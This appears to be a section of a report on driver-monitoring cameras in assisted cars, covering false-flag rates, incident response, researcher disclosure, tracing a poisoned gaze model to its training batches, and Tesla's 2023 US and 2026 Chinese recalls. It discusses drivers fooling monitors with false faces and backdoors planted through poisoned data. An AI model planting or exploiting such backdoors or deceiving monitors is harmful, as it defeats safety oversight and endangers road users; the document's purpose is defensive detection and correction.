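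Crash reports are a less complete source. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found that Tesla did not learn of every crash involving its driver assistance, even severe ones. The car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged aerial to send a report, and Tesla mostly received data only when an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags fire in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Most other makers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims.

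The car's checks on its own cameras can fail too. NHTSA (2026) found that, in crashes involving Tesla's road-facing cameras, the system either did not detect that conditions had impaired the view or did not warn the driver until just before impact. A maker should therefore test its in-service checks by causing the faults they are supposed to detect.

### A hundred false reports a day

Suppose a maker has a million cars in service, and a check wrongly flags 1 car in 10,000 each day:

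1,000,000 × 1 / 10,000 = 100 false reports a day

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 25 hours, or a day's work for about three people. A large carmaker can afford that, but five such checks would need about 16 people.

How often a flag is right depends on how many drivers are cheating. If 1,000 of a million drivers use a false face, and the check catches half of them but also wrongly flags 100 other drivers, 500 of the day's 600 flags are right. If an update defeats the trick and only 10 drivers find a way around the update, 5 of 105 flags are right, which makes a flag a poor basis for accusing anyone.

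Automatic responses therefore have to be mild. If every flag locked the driver out of driver assistance for a week, about 700 honest drivers would be locked out at any given time. A request to grip the wheel barely inconveniences them, so the car can make one without waiting for a reviewer. Thousands of failed tags in an hour justify a firmer response, whether the cause is an attacker or a faulty cable.

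Repeated flags are stronger evidence that something is wrong, but the cause may again be a driver's glasses. A person should therefore review these cases before the maker restricts driver assistance. If the reviewer has no pictures, they may have to ask the owner for permission to see a short recording, or offer a workshop visit.

The daily total of flags can show that something has changed, even when individual flags aren't useful. If false flags are independent and average 100 a day, the total would exceed 130 by chance less than once a year. If a trick spreads online and adds 40 flags a day, the team can detect the increase without knowing which cars caused it.

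Smaller changes show up only when the team breaks the total down by software version, country and model. If 20,000 cars have a new gaze model, they should produce about 2 false flags a day. Twelve a day would be alarming, even though the fleet's total of 110 would look normal.

### From a report to a correction

1. Confirm the fault. The team saves the logs, then tries to reproduce the problem in a parked car with the same software. It repeats the test without the suspected object.

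2. Contain it. The maker can stop releasing the affected version, replace a stolen key, or make the assistance ask for a hand on the wheel more often. Any restriction should start with the next trip.

3. Correct it with a signed update. The update should go to a small group of cars first. In a group of 10,000, the check in the example produces one false flag a day, so a doubling would be hard to see on the first day. After a week the team would expect 7 flags, and 14 would be a good reason to pause.

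4. Test the correction. The testers repeat the original attack on the old and new software, then try variations and let someone who knows about the fix try to get around it. They should do this before the first cars receive the update, and check the results again in service.

5. Notify the authorities. This may have to happen much earlier. In the US, a maker has five working days to report a safety defect once it has determined that one exists. UN Regulation 155 requires a report on the results of monitoring at least once a year, including new attacks.

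6. Publish. Owners need to know which cars are affected and how to get the update. The exact method of attack can wait until most cars have it.

Reports from the public can help show whether a correction worked if drivers notice the fault. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard it had found (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). Tesla had released an update in early 2022. According to *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, there were 300 reports when the inquiry began, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the inquiry closed.

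A fall in complaints would be almost meaningless for a deceived driver monitor. Drivers who have silenced the warnings on purpose don't complain, and someone whose cap happens to trigger a backdoor is probably happy to get fewer warnings.

### Reports from outside researchers

An outsider may find a fault before the maker does, and needs a way to report it. The maker should publish a contact address with an encryption key, say how soon it will reply, and promise not to sue people who test their own cars in good faith and who keep the method private while the maker works on a correction. It should also agree on a publication date with them. Software companies often set this at 90 days after the report, but a camera fault may take longer to correct if the supplier has to retrain a model.

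Many such programmes exclude attacks that require physical access, which for a driver monitor would include the false face. The maker should state that its programme accepts reports about deceived cameras and faulty models as well as conventional software flaws.

A useful report gives the car's model and software version, the lighting, the number of attempts and successes, and the results of the same test without the fake. Researchers should test in a parked car or on a closed track. If the maker doesn't respond, they can report the problem to the regulator.

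### Tracing a poisoned model to its data

If an ordinary object makes the driver monitor wrongly report that the driver is attentive, the team has to find out whether someone planted the fault. The car's log should include the hash of the model that was running, so that the team can find the model's training record and the batches of data used to train it.

The maker can narrow the search by testing the object on its earlier models. If it has released 12 and the newest one fails, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, finding the first faulty model in at most four tests. The poison was probably in the data added for that version, but it may have arrived earlier in amounts too small to have an effect until more was added.

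If the team added eight batches, it can retrain without four of them, check whether the object still triggers the backdoor, and then split the half that contains the poison in the same way. Three rounds identify the batch if only one is poisoned. If several are poisoned, either half may be enough to plant the backdoor, which makes the results confusing, and leaving out all eight is safer.

Drivers should not have to wait for this. The maker can re-release, under a new version number, the last model that passed the test. Doing so may bring back faults that later models corrected, so the team has to weigh those faults against the backdoor.

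Once the team knows the source, it trains and screens a replacement model without that source's data, as it would for poison found before release. It also looks up every other model that used the data. A batch of cabin pictures may also have been used to train the eye-closure and liveness models, or the gaze model of a different car.

### The US recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US because the controls on Autopilot, its Level 2 driver-assistance system, "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By then, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

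For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. They could satisfy the monitor without deceiving it, because it relied on weak evidence of whether they were watching the road.

The remedy had five parts:

- an optional way of switching on Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, which made it more obvious when the steering had switched off
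- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera was available
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 recalled cars as remedied in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,007,492, or 98.8 per cent, by the end of 2025. Even with wireless updates, about 209,000 cars still lacked the remedy at the first count, which is a good reason to delay publishing the details of an attack.

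The remedy's effect on safety was much less clear. In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Its preliminary analysis had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six followed a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident.

The 20 crashes recorded in four and a half months do not show whether the remedy worked, because the cars received the update gradually and the count was preliminary. The monthly rate was lower than in roughly the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. A fair comparison needs the distance driven with and without the remedy, which is why NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly figures.

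With the cabin camera obscured, the regulator's test centre could not identify any difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it. Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated-driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" that much analysis had gone into proving the changes would improve safety.

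### The Chinese recall of August 2026

China's market regulator (市场监管总局) announced a similar recall on 21 August 2026. Its notice, *特斯拉（上海）有限公司、特斯拉汽车（北京）有限公司召回部分国产及进口纯电动汽车* (2026), covers 2,740,642 Model 3 and Model Y cars built in China between March 2019 and December 2025. The stated defect is that the existing monitoring does not adequately alert drivers who look away from the road while the car is steering under Level 2 assistance.

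The remedy is a wireless update that adds cabin-camera monitoring to the existing torque check. Tesla's service centres will contact the owners of cars that cannot update this way. In 2021 Tesla said the cabin cameras in its Chinese cars were not switched on, citing privacy and Chinese law, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) recalls over 2 million cars in China* (2026).

| | US recall, 2023 | Chinese recall, 2026 |
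|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,031,220 | 2,740,642 |
| Stated defect | Controls may not prevent misuse | Too little warning when the driver looks away |
| Main change | Stricter checks, suspensions and larger warnings | Camera monitoring added to torque sensing |
| Evidence about the remedy | 20 crashes in updated cars, and no earlier warnings with the camera obscured | No published test against deception found |

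The notice mentions no test against deception. Such a test would be worthwhile, because drivers in China had already deceived the camera monitoring in Tesla's more advanced driver assistance earlier that year, according to Electrek.

An August 2025 notice from Chinese regulators, 市场监管总局、工业和信息化部's *市场监管总局 工业和信息化部关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025), provides for defect investigations into cyberattacks and software vulnerabilities, with recalls where necessary. It also calls for a special investigation of inadequate driver monitoring. A camera that accepts a false face could plausibly be investigated under either provision.

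Testers could compare the same car before and after the update, with the camera working normally, with its view blocked and with a false face in front of it. NHTSA's findings in the US make the blocked-view test important. If the updated car relies on torque alone when the camera cannot see the driver, it is using the method that the Chinese regulator judged inadequate.
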